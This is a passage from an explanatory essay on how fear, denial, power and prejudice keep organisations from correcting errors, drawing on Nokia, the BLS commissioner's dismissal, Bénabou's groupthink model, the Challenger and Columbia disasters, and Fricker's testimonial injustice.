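A few people did speak frankly. One software leader, who had earned millions of euros at Nokia and had little to fear from anyone there, confronted the top managers, and they sidelined him. Another manager lost responsibilities because somebody else always promised to meet the schedule he considered impossible. The executives heard these warnings but didn't believe them, and they lacked the software expertise to check who was right. Vuori and Huy contrast them with Steve Jobs at Apple, who also frightened his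 subordinates but was so closely involved with the iPhone that they could not easily mislead him about it. Fear seems to do the most harm when leaders can learn about problems only by asking their subordinates.

Vuori and Huy carried out the interviews after Nokia's decline, when former managers had reason to blame their bosses' tempers. They reduced this problem by asking people at different levels about the same events, and by finding signs of fear in documents from the time, including a 2007 news article about fear driving Nokia staff to join unions. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them confirmed the main findings. Still, a single extreme case can't show how much of the decline was due to fear and how much to an old operating system that was hard to modernise. Nokia was also able to change. Vuori and Huy (2022), in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions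 During Strategy Making*, say that the way people there managed top executives' emotions helped the company move from phones to networks.

### Why one punishment silences many

Milliken and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that whistleblowers typically suffer in their careers and personal lives, and that others sometimes see them as traitors. Such research may overstate the average risk, because someone whose boss quietly fixes the problem rarely becomes known as a whistleblower. But other employees also judge the risk by the conspicuous cases they hear about. Many people at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, knew its finances were shaky. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president who raised the problem, blamed a culture of intimidation for the others' silence.

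A calculation shows how making an example of one person can silence an office. Suppose the tester values getting the fault fixed at £2,000 and thinks a warning has a 50% chance of achieving it. Speaking is worth £1,000 to him. If the manager punishes him, he will lose a promotion worth £10,000, so he speaks only if he puts the risk of punishment below 10%. He thinks there is a 90% chance that she is tolerant and punishes 2% of those who bring bad news, and a 10% chance that she is vindictive and punishes half of them. He therefore puts the overall risk at about 7% and speaks.

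If she then openly denies somebody a promotion for bringing bad news, the tester should think it about 74% likely that she is vindictive, because a vindictive manager is 25 times as likely to do this as one who isn't. His risk rises to about 37%, so he and everyone else who saw what happened and reasons the same way stay silent.

Even an ambiguous event can have this effect. Suppose a colleague who spoke up misses a promotion, as 30% of candidates do anyway. The tester's suspicion that she is vindictive rises only to about 19%, but that is enough to raise the risk to 11%. Morrison and Milliken describe how such a story can spread by word of mouth until people generally believe that management punishes dissent, whatever the real reason for the decision. Milliken and colleagues point out that fear makes this worse, because frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear.

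Doubt that speaking up will change anything can keep people silent even when no one is punished. If the tester thought his warning had only a 30% chance of changing anything, speaking up would be worth £600 to him, less than the £680 he expects to lose at the original risk of about 7%.

Silence can outlast the event that caused it, partly because a tolerant manager cannot show that she is tolerant when nobody speaks up. Morrison and Milliken suggest bringing in new top managers, whom staff can judge afresh, and letting people report anonymously. Legal protection for whistleblowers also helps by making punishment less likely or less harmful.

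### The dismissal of the US statistics chief

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) provides a recent test of whether a public dismissal silences officials. On 1 August 2025, it reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Donald Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes his posts, in which he called the numbers "RIGGED" to make him and the Republicans look bad. He also accused McEntarfer of faking figures before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris.

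The White House also questioned the bureau's competence. In *BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence* (2025), it accused the bureau under McEntarfer of repeatedly publishing overly optimistic figures and quietly revising them later. In September, the White House added in *BLS Revisions Show President Trump Was Right* (2025) that the bureau had just cut its job count for the year to March 2025 by 911,000, the biggest revision on record.

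The facts count against the charge of rigging. Good Morning America pointed out that the bureau announced a downward revision of 818,000 jobs on 21 August 2024, before the election, when the news could only hurt Harris. The first figures for May and June 2025 had also made Trump's record look better than it was. Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025) reported that William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in 2019, called the firing "a dangerous precedent". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a joint statement in which Beach, the former commissioner Erica Groshen and others called the stated rationale "without merit".

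The complaint about revisions has more substance, since the revisions were large. But Bloom and colleagues rank those of 1 August only 28th in size among 482 jobs reports since 1985. The economics blog Econbrowser (2025) calculated that, by the same standard, six earlier commissioners should have lost their jobs, including Beach, whom Trump kept.

When the bureau revises an early estimate, it publicly corrects its first number using data it received later. A president should be able to remove an official who does bad work, but if the bureau's head loses her job over a large revision, her successors have a reason to keep the next one small. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that officials might "massage" future data to suit the president's message.

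Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate the economic cost of the lost trust. An index of economic policy uncertainty, based on newspaper articles, rose by about 50% between the week before the firing and the week after. They attributed between 19% and 70% of the rise to the firing, depending on the method, and estimated that this reduced output by roughly $20 billion. The estimate is rough, as the width of that range shows, and Groshen, one of its authors, had signed the protest. It also measures how outsiders reacted, not whether anyone at the bureau had become more cautious.

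So far the bureau has continued to publish bad news. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) found no evidence of manipulation and noted that the bureau had reported job losses in several months. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, but withdrew him after some Republicans objected. The Senate then confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the bureau, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. Hours earlier, the bureau had announced its largest downward revisions since the ones before McEntarfer's dismissal. In December it reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs, when economists expected a gain of 90,000, and revised the two previous months down by 78,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

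The bureau's staff differ from Nokia's middle managers in ways that may explain this. They publish on a regular schedule, so people would notice a missing report. The commissioner is the only political appointee, and Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods. The bureau's ability to measure the economy has declined more visibly than its willingness to report what it finds. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, after mass layoffs and resignations across the government. It has also reduced the sample for its consumer price index. A 43-day government shutdown prevented it from publishing an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history.

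The staff may lose their protection. The administration plans to move an estimated 50,000 federal employees, mostly career staff who work on policy, into a category that unions say would make them easier to fire and replace with loyalists. Groshen told Mutikani she feared the government would use the category for staff at the statistical agencies too.

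## Why leaders disbelieve bad news

The president fired Erika McEntarfer over job figures that had reached the White House on time and intact, and he called them rigged. Correction failed at the third step, because the person in charge did not believe the report.

Disbelief is often reasonable. The retail manager has some grounds to doubt a tester who preferred a different supplier, but she may also doubt his trial results because she would hate them to be true. Her doubt is then a motivated belief, meaning one she holds partly because it is pleasant or useful. Outsiders find it hard to tell motivated doubt from reasonable doubt, because someone who wants to reject a report can usually find a respectable reason.

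### The comfort and cost of denial

In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) modelled denial as a choice, conscious or not. Everyone in the group he modelled sees the same news, so nobody can hide it or has to guess what the others know. Members enjoy looking forward to a good future and dread a bad one, so ignoring bad news makes them feel better for a while, but it also leads them to make worse decisions.

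Suppose six people at the retail chain are preparing the new stock software. All of them have seen the results of the trial, and each must decide whether to keep working towards the September launch. One member's eventual payoff is

U = θ[αe + (1 − α)ē]

Here e is 1 if he carries on and 0 if he stops, and ē is the fraction of his colleagues who carry on. A share α of the outcome depends on his own choice, and the rest depends on theirs. The value of the launch, θ, is θ_H if the software is sound and θ_L if it is faulty.

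While he waits for the outcome, he also feels hope or dread worth s times the payoff he expects. Carrying on takes effort c. Putting the trial out of his mind takes effort m, which might be mental strain or the trouble of avoiding the tester. If we ignore Bénabou's discounting of later payoffs, his total is U + s × (the U he expects) − ce, minus m if he is in denial.

Now suppose the trial went badly and a fraction λ of his colleagues face the facts and stop work. If he faces them too, he expects (1 − α)(1 − λ)θ_L, because the colleagues in denial will carry on. If he is in denial, he thinks the software is sound and everyone will carry on, so he expects θ_H. Assuming that he doesn't suspect himself of denial, his net gain from it is

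G = s[θ_H − (1 − α)(1 − λ)θ_L] − (c + m − αθ_L)

A leader chooses to deny bad news if the comfort of imagining a better future than he would otherwise expect outweighs the drawbacks. The drawbacks are wasted effort, the strain of denial and the effect of his own mistake on the outcome.

### Why denial spreads in some groups and fades in others

Let s = 0.5, α = 0.2, θ_H = 100, c = 15 and m = 35. Suppose launching faulty software would do serious damage, so θ_L = −50. Denial then leaves him 60 worse off: 15 from effort, 35 from strain and 10 from his own share of the damage.

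If his colleagues face the facts, they stop work and he has no loss to fear. Denial would let him look forward to 100 instead of 0, which is worth 50 to him. That is too little to justify denial, so he faces the facts too. If his colleagues are all in denial, he knows he will lose 40 because they will keep working. Looking forward to 100 instead of −40 is worth 70 to him, so he joins them in denial. The same six people could therefore respond to the same trial by all stopping or by all carrying on, and in either case none of them would want to act differently from the others.

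The opposite happens if the software saves less than the supplier promised but is still worth having. Let θ_L = 40. Carrying on does some good in this case, so he loses only 42 by denying the bad news. If his colleagues have faced the facts, the comfort of denial is worth 50 to him, and he chooses denial. If they are in denial and carrying on, he can expect 32 from their work even after admitting the bad news. The comfort of denial is then worth only 34, so he faces the facts.

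Bénabou calls this the principle of "Mutually Assured Delusion". People deny reality when other people's delusions have made it worse, and face it when those delusions have made it better. The numbers above give the same results if the team member knows he tends to ignore bad news and allows for it, provided he initially thought the software was 90% likely to be sound.

The model implies that denial spreads most easily among people who share a fate and can't escape it. Enron's employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never sold it, although they could have at nearly any point. In such groups, worse news can push even realistic people into denial, so a tester who makes his warning more alarming may make it less welcome.

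There is better evidence that individuals deny bad news than that denial spreads. Bénabou cites experiments in which Eil and Rao, and separately Möbius and colleagues, told people how they ranked on an intelligence test. Participants adjusted their beliefs less after bad news than after good news, and some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random. Later evidence is less clear. Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, found no difference between how people responded to news they cared about and to neutral news. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief across a whole firm or market.

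### Why subordinates adopt their leaders' beliefs

Members of a team may harm one another about equally, but a manager can usually harm her staff much more than they can harm her. If she insists on launching faulty software, they may lose their jobs. If a stock clerk puts too much effort into the launch, the manager loses very little. Her denial of bad news therefore gives the staff a strong reason to ignore it too, while their denial gives her hardly any reason to do so.

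Bénabou proved that when this imbalance is large enough, beliefs can pass almost entirely downwards. Whether the manager faces bad news then depends on her own susceptibility to hope and dread, and her staff follow her if she faces it fully or denies it completely. He suggests that a dictator can likewise do without constant censorship, because people who have to live under a regime tend to persuade themselves that it isn't so bad.

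These subordinates differ from Prendergast's yes-men, who report the boss's opinion without sharing it. A yes-man might tell the truth in an anonymous survey or under a better bonus scheme, but staff who have come to believe in the September launch will recommend it even anonymously. If their manager asks ten of them, all ten will sincerely endorse a view they got from her.

What people do with their own money can help distinguish sincere believers from yes-men. Bénabou cites a study by Cheng and colleagues of mid-level managers in the business of packaging mortgages into securities. Near the peak of the American housing bubble, these managers were more likely than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries to buy a house, and they were slower to sell when prices fell. People who were only deceiving their customers would have had no reason to do this. The finding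 doesn't show where the managers got their optimism, which could have come from the market as easily as from their bosses.

### Power and advice

A leader may also dismiss good information because having power makes her surer of her own judgement. Psychologists test this by asking people to estimate something, showing them another person's estimate, and letting them revise their own. They calculate the weight a person gives to the advice as (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate). If the retail manager thinks the software will save 100 hours a month, hears 60 from the tester and settles on 90, she gives his advice a weight of 0.25. When neither person is known to be more accurate, averaging the two estimates (a weight of 0.5) is usually a good strategy.

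*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports two such experiments, in which some participants wrote about a time when they had power over others and some about a time when they lacked it. Among 254 adults guessing the value of coins in jars, those who had written about having power gave advice a weight of 0.19. Those who had written about lacking power gave it 0.28, and a control group who wrote about their recent meals gave it 0.26. The high-power group were also more confident in their first guesses, although these were no more accurate.

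In the second experiment, 126 students estimated university tuition fees, and the weights were 0.19 and 0.25. The high-power group's final answers were off by $10,015 on average and the low-power group's by $8,748, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

These effects are small compared with people's general reluctance to take advice. With the weights from the coin experiment, a manager who felt powerful would move from 100 hours to about 92, and one who felt powerless to about 89. Both would stay well above the average of 80.

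Writing about power for a few minutes is also very different from holding it for years. See and colleagues partly addressed this by surveying 208 people about to start business school, whose coworkers rated how open they were to advice. Those who reported more power at work got slightly lower ratings, but the unadjusted correlation was only −0.09 and not statistically significant. It became significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as whether coworkers considered the person a good leader. Coworkers rated people they considered good leaders as much more open to advice.

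Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, found much larger effects with a similar writing task. In one experiment with coin jars, 132 students received advice from either a novice or someone who had practised with feedback. The high-power group gave advice an average weight of 0.14, against 0.63 for the low-power group. The high-power group ignored experienced advisers in about 76% of judgements and novices in 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. The low-power group ignored experienced advisers 9% of the time.

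In another of their experiments, participants who felt powerful felt more competitive when the adviser was among the top 5% of past performers, which helped to explain why they ignored the advice. Tost and colleagues suggest that an expert threatens a powerful person's standing. When they encouraged powerful participants to feel cooperative towards the adviser, those participants gave experts' advice more weight than novices' advice.

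There is reason to be wary of the larger effects because one of the three authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of research misconduct, which she denies. *Report of Inquiry Committee Concerning Allegations against Dr. Francesca Gino* (Amabile and Kaplan, 2022) examined four allegations, all concerning other articles. The Many Co-Authors project asked all 143 of Gino's co-authors where the data in their joint articles came from, and it publishes their answers without vetting them. Gino was not involved in See and colleagues' experiments, so their smaller effects are the safer guide until somebody repeats the experiments that found larger ones.

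*When Power Makes Others Speechless*, by Tost, Gino and Larrick, reports that formal leaders who feel powerful dominate the conversation, and that their teams then communicate less and perform worse. The same caution applies to this finding, but if it is right, a leader's sense of power prevents some people from reporting problems in the first place.

### Managers who feel inadequate

Self-doubt, like confidence, can make powerful people less open to advice. In a field study reported in *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) found that managers who doubted they could meet the expectations of their job asked for less input than other managers did, and their employees spoke up less.

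The researchers then ran an experiment to test the cause, making some participants feel less capable as managers. These participants asked for less input, thought worse of an employee who spoke up, and were less willing to carry out his suggestion. Defensiveness explained the effect. Advice on how to improve a department can feel like proof that its manager is failing.

The two sets of findings are compatible because people can be sure of an estimate but unsure whether they deserve their position. A secure manager may ignore the tester because she thinks she knows better, while an insecure one may avoid asking him because he might know better. Tost and colleagues found something close to the second case when powerful people faced experts. Criticising an overconfident leader in public may therefore be a poor way to make her listen, since it may leave her with less confidence and more to defend.

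### Groupthink and its critics

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1972 that the group around the leader causes many bad decisions. Bénabou lists the eight symptoms that Janis called "groupthink". Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings together, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of outsiders. They pressure dissenters, censor themselves and mistake silence for agreement, and some act as "mindguards" who protect the group from unwelcome information.

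Janis's best-known case was the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President John F. Kennedy, opposed the plan in private but said little in the decisive meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Robert Kennedy had taken him aside and told him to stop objecting because the president had made up his mind. Janis contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when many of the same men argued openly and the president stayed away from some of their meetings.

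Historians and psychologists have since questioned whether Janis's cases fit his theory. *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (Kramer, 1998) uses records that were not available to Janis and argues that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson were guided more by political calculation than by a wish for harmony. A president who fears looking weak if he cancels an invasion may believe every warning about it and go ahead anyway. Correction then fails when he has to act, so inviting more critics to the meeting would not help.

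*Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (Tetlock et al., 1992) systematically compared historians' accounts of such decisions. It found that the symptoms of groupthink tended to occur together, in broadly the cases where Janis had seen them, but it found little support for his view that close-knit groups are especially prone to them. Poor procedures, such as the leader promoting his own view, predicted the symptoms better than how close-knit the group was.

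Bénabou's model can account for seven of the eight symptoms, all except the mindguards, without assuming that members like one another. In the model, a group's cohesion is how much each person's payoff depends on the others (1 − α). Colleagues who would all be ruined by the same failure are therefore at risk even if they dislike one another, and much more so than friends who can easily change jobs.

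### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-ring seals. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then held a private discussion, in which one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They returned to the call and recommended launching.

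Engineers had noticed the fault and reported it to the managers on a teleconference, but the officials who gave final approval never heard about their objections. In an appendix to *Groupthink*, Bénabou quotes the official inquiry, which was surprised that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

He also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, who found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

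The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, investigated, and concluded each time that the risk was acceptable. Each safe return made further damage look more normal. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". The engineers took part in it as fully as the managers did, and she argued that nobody had suppressed anything or knowingly broken the rules.

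In her account, the warning on the night before launch failed because it was weak by NASA's usual standards. The engineers had little data on cold weather, and O-rings had also been damaged on a warm day. Their warning also contradicted their own earlier advice that the joint was safe to fly. The managers demanded better evidence, as they did at every such meeting.

Vaughan explains the years before the accident well. Even a fearless engineer with an open-minded boss would have reported that the risk was acceptable, because he believed it was. Her argument is less convincing about the final evening. Thiokol changed its recommendation only after its most important customer objected, and its own engineers still opposed the launch. The original advice would probably have stood if the objections had come from someone with no power over Thiokol. In that sense, authority did block the correction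 that night, although the engineers' earlier judgements had made this easier.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later, in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing to see how badly it was damaged, but managers refused to ask for them. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

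Vaughan helped write the official report on the accident, and the investigators used her idea. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights. According to passages that Bénabou quotes, engineers and managers had "normalized" such problems until their experience of past flights worked like an "elastic waistband", stretching to fit ever larger departures from the design. Engineers assessed the damage with a computer program, although the piece of debris was 400 times larger than the objects the program was designed for.

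The investigators also blamed managers for resisting information during the flight. They found that programme leaders had decided the foam was only a maintenance problem long before anyone analysed it. Because managers refused the pictures, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that could have proved it. The inquiry concluded that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, since in high-risk work people should have to show that an operation is safe.

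Normalisation can explain why managers expected the foam to be harmless, but it doesn't fully explain why they turned down a chance to check. Under Bénabou's model, they may have been avoiding dread, because people have least to gain from looking when they think they can't act on what they see. The manager who led the mission team remarked during the flight that there wasn't much they could do about such damage. If she was right, the pictures could only have brought dread. But a busy manager who felt no dread might also decide that information she couldn't act on was useless. The investigators later concluded that NASA might have been able to send another shuttle to rescue the crew, so the belief that nothing could be done also needed checking.

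Bénabou chose these passages because they illustrate denial, so they can't test his model against competing models. They do show that people can change their standards of evidence in good faith. Nobody at NASA expected to gain from losing a shuttle, so deliberate deception is an unlikely explanation.

### Telling denial from morale

Inquiries into both accidents criticised NASA's "can-do" attitude, but the same attitude helps people start companies and win matches from behind. Bénabou separates useful morale from harmful denial by asking whether the group would still want everyone to carry on if the bad news were true. A football team two goals down benefits if its players keep trying, even if most of them would give up after an honest look at the odds. But continuing to prepare a shuttle for launch with faulty seals endangers its crew.

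In the simplified model, shared denial makes the group better off on average only if (1 + s)θ_L exceeds c + m. When the new stock software is merely disappointing, the left side is 1.5 × 40 = 60 and the right side is 50, so the team gains from denial. When the software does serious damage, the left side is −75 and the team clearly loses from denial. This result assumes people know their group tends to ignore bad news. Denial then comforts them in bad times, but they enjoy good news less because they can't fully trust it. For example, a manager whose staff always report success gets little pleasure from hearing that a project has succeeded.

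But people in denial will misjudge θ_L itself. NASA's managers would have said that a foam strike was a minor problem, and on that view optimism did no harm. How a group treats evidence is therefore more useful to watch than how cheerful it is. A confident team can work hard towards a launch and still run another trial, and its members can say in advance what result would make them stop. A team in denial turns down tests that would take little effort, or raises the standard of proof after a bad result.

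People who have committed themselves may refuse to listen even when they would be better off facing the facts. Bénabou therefore argues that organisations should protect dissenters in advance.

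## How authority decides whose evidence counts

Managers at Morton Thiokol listened to their engineers before overruling them. Other people who notice a fault are not heard at all, because those in charge don't see them as people who could recognise one. Suppose a stock clerk in one of the ninety shops tells head office that the new system is losing orders. If head office files his message under "staff complaints about change", it has no record of a fault and can't begin to correct it.

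### Testimonial injustice

In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion: "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses this scene to introduce her account of how prejudice affects whom people believe. She argues that a hearer should give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence of the speaker's truthfulness warrants, and commits a testimonial injustice by giving less because of prejudice.

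Fricker's central case is a prejudice about social identity, such as race, sex or class, that follows a person through many areas of life. She illustrates it with the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. An all-white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, of beating and raping a white woman, although his lawyer has shown that the attacker led with his left fist and Robinson's left arm is disabled. On her reading, prejudice affects the jurors' judgement itself, so they sincerely disbelieve him.

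Prejudices can also be much narrower. Fricker imagines referees at a science journal who are dogmatically opposed to a research method and so give too little credence to anyone who uses it. She counts this as testimonial injustice too, although the prejudice doesn't expose the researchers to unfairness in court or the housing market.

Fricker doesn't count an honest mistake as testimonial injustice, even a careless one. In another of her examples, an ethicist discounts a man's views on moral philosophy because a website lists him under medical sciences, when he is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department. She has underrated him, but not out of prejudice. She will presumably change her mind once she learns what his job is, whereas the jurors trusted Tom Robinson less when they were told more about him.

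Fricker thinks prejudice usually lowers a speaker's credibility only a little, which is sometimes enough to stop the hearer from believing him. Suppose the retail manager will pause the launch if she thinks the software is more likely than not to be faulty, and she initially puts the chance of a fault at 20%. The clerk reports eight in ten real faults, and when there is no fault he raises a false alarm one time in ten. His warning should therefore raise her estimate to about 67%. If she wrongly assumes that shop staff raise false alarms three times in ten, her estimate rises only to 40% and she goes ahead with the launch. An independent warning from a second clerk would raise it to 64%, but only if she treats it as new evidence rather than more complaining from the shops.

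### Active ignorance

Most ignorance is harmless. *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance*, a later essay by Fricker, points out that human minds are limited, so people have to be ignorant of nearly everything, including the number of hairs on their own heads. The philosopher Charles Mills distinguished such innocent ignorance from a less innocent kind in an interview, *Ignorance, Innocent and Otherwise* (Mills and Ferner). Innocent ignorance includes not knowing about undiscovered planets, or not knowing quantum mechanics because one never studied it. The less innocent kind occurs when people could easily find something out but don't want to, or their society discourages them from looking.

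Mills was mainly interested in what he called white ignorance. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes his definition of it as "a non-knowing that is not contingent", in which white racism or white domination plays a crucial causal role. In the interview, he added that this ignorance helps sustain the domination. He attributed it to the way upbringing, schooling and social position affect what people learn and overlook, not to differences in how white people's brains work.

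José Medina, another philosopher, calls ignorance active when the ignorant person helps to maintain it, for instance by avoiding certain questions or explaining away the answers. *Ignorance, Arrogance, and Privilege* similarly describes active ignorance as that of people who are "invested in not knowing". One way to distinguish it from a lack of information is to supply the information. A manager who simply hasn't heard about the lost orders will welcome the clerk's message, whereas an actively ignorant manager will dismiss it, perhaps by objecting that it came through the wrong channel, and will again be unaware of the problem next month.

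Active ignorance overlaps with motivated belief, but it can arise without anyone wanting to believe something. The manager may have inherited a reporting system that has no place for clerks' observations and never wondered why. Mills also described how people later forget that they ignored something. If the project's official history records that nobody raised concerns, the next clerk to raise one will look like a crank.

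Active ignorance can persist even when an organisation collects a lot of information from its staff. Medina (2013), in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, builds on Fricker's observation that, in particular settings, people tend not to ask certain groups for information, and sometimes treat a speaker as a mere object to extract it from. He adds that people may be free to answer questions but not to ask them. The retail chain may log how fast each clerk scans goods, which makes him a source of data. It may send him a survey about the new screens, which makes him an informant. He becomes what Medina calls an inquirer only when he can ask why the stockroom count differs from the computer's and expect somebody to look into it. A survey only about screens won't reveal the lost orders, however honestly he fills it in.

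### The argument that power breeds ignorance

Mills and Medina both support a more general argument, which one can set out as follows:

1. People learn most about those they depend on, and the powerful depend less on understanding their subordinates than their subordinates depend on understanding them.
2. People discover many of their mistakes because someone contradicts them, and few people contradict the powerful.
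3. Some knowledge would cost the powerful their comfort or weaken their claim to what they have, so they gain from not knowing it.
4. Nothing else makes up for what they miss.
5. The powerful therefore tend to be ignorant of how their decisions affect the people below them.

In *The Epistemology of Resistance*, Medina links privilege to bad habits of mind. People who don't need to know become lazy about finding out, people whom others always treat as authorities become arrogant, and people who never face consequences for their errors become closed-minded. According to Ferguson's review of the book, Medina also thinks the arrogance of the privileged can keep them from noticing their own insensitivity.

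The claim about need is plausible. A clerk has to learn what puts the manager in a bad mood, while the manager can run the chain for years without learning how the clerk counts boxes. Mills quoted an earlier writer's remark that black Americans understood white Americans better than white Americans understood them. But people don't always learn what they have reason to learn. Those at the bottom may be too tired to work out how the system treats them, and they often accept what others believe about them. The psychologist John Jost reports that 40 to 50% of members of disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show an implicit bias against their own group. What people at the bottom know is also local, so the clerk may understand the stockroom perfectly and know nothing about the chain's debts.

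There is better evidence that people seldom contradict the powerful. Most of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept something important from a boss. In experiments, people who felt powerful gave less weight to advice. Fricker imagines a boy from a ruling elite whose school and accent make others treat him as an authority all his life. He may become so dogmatic and closed to criticism that his admirers have, in a sense, made a fool of him. But the premise fits entrenched authority better than power in general, because some powerful people hear contradiction every day. A prime minister faces an opposition that gains by exposing her errors, and a chief executive may see customers leave for a competitor.

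Powerful people gain from ignorance only about some subjects. The owner of a coal mine may gain from not knowing that dust is slowly destroying his miners' lungs, because if he knew, he would have to pay for ventilation or live with the guilt. He gains nothing from not knowing about a build-up of gas that could blow up the mine. Ignorance should therefore be greatest where the harm is slow and falls on other people. But a benefit from ignorance doesn't prove that the benefit caused it, since the owner may never have heard of lung disease. Showing the cause would take further evidence, such as his having dismissed a doctor who wanted to examine the miners.

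It is also unclear who "the powerful" are. McGoey (2024), in *Hierarchies of White Advantage and Reciprist Epistemology*, objects that Mills's idea treats white people as a single block and obscures what poor people of different races have in common. An unemployed white miner belongs to Mills's dominant group, but he has nobody to silence and gains little from misunderstanding his neighbours. The argument works best when applied to particular positions, such as mine owner or minister, and to what the people in them can ignore without harming themselves.

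### Buying information and trusting experts

An obvious objection to the premise that nothing makes up for the missing knowledge is that powerful people can buy information. A chief executive has analysts, auditors and consultants, and a government has a census and an intelligence service. On most subjects, powerful people are much better informed than the people they govern.

This refutes any claim that power makes people ignorant in general. But buyers get answers to the questions they think of asking. The retail manager can pay for an accurate report on scanning speeds in all ninety shops and still not learn that orders are disappearing. Many of the people who sell information also depend on the buyer for their next contract, so they have the same reasons as employees to slant it. Money helps most when it pays for someone who can choose the questions and whom the buyer can't easily punish,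 such as an independent auditor, but a leader who wants to avoid a subject is unlikely to hire one.

Another objection is that it is usually rational to trust experts over other people. Suppose an engineer is right about the software nine times in ten, a clerk is right six times in ten, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the engineer has about an 86% chance of being right, so the manager should believe the engineer. This does the clerk no injustice on Fricker's account, which asks only that credibility match the evidence. Fricker also accepts that people must often rely on generalisations about who is likely to know.

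The objection is sound, but it justifies less deference than experts often get. The engineer's record concerns databases, and the clerk is the expert on whether a box the computer lists as delivered is actually in the stockroom. The manager also needs evidence that the engineer is right nine times in ten, and his rank and confidence are poor evidence of that. Even when deferring to the engineer is rational, he is wrong in one disagreement in seven. Checking the stockroom takes five minutes, so the manager should do it.

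Outsiders can seldom check an expert's record easily, so they mostly rely on other experts, who decide whose papers to publish and whose research to fund. If those experts are wrong or are protecting themselves, outsiders who defer to them have no way to tell.

### When a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of Planck's idea on ordinary research in the life sciences, where a leading figure may find it easier to keep new ideas out.

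They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. Using a program that groups articles by their keywords and the words in their titles and abstracts, they found 3,076 narrow subfields in which these stars had recently worked. They matched these with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who were still alive. The comparison matters because research topics rise and decline anyway, and a simple count before and after a death would mix up the two effects. They estimated

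E[y_it] = exp(β₁After_it + β₂After_it × Died_i + f(age_it) + δ_t + γ_i)

Here y_it is the number of papers in subfield i in year t, excluding the star's own. After is 1 in the years following the death, or following the same date in a matched subfield. Died is 1 only if the subfield lost its star. The remaining terms allow for the subfield's age, the calendar year and fixed differences between subfields. The effect of the death is β₂, a proportional change of e^β₂ − 1 in the number of papers.

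After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the matched subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the deaths, and the gap widened over the following years.

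The number of papers by non-collaborators that later ranked among the most cited 1% in the life sciences rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not increase. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions using newer ideas from elsewhere, but they did not generally overturn what the star had believed.

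### Whether the stars blocked their rivals

Azoulay and colleagues found little support for the natural explanation that the stars had been rejecting outsiders' papers and grant applications. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals.

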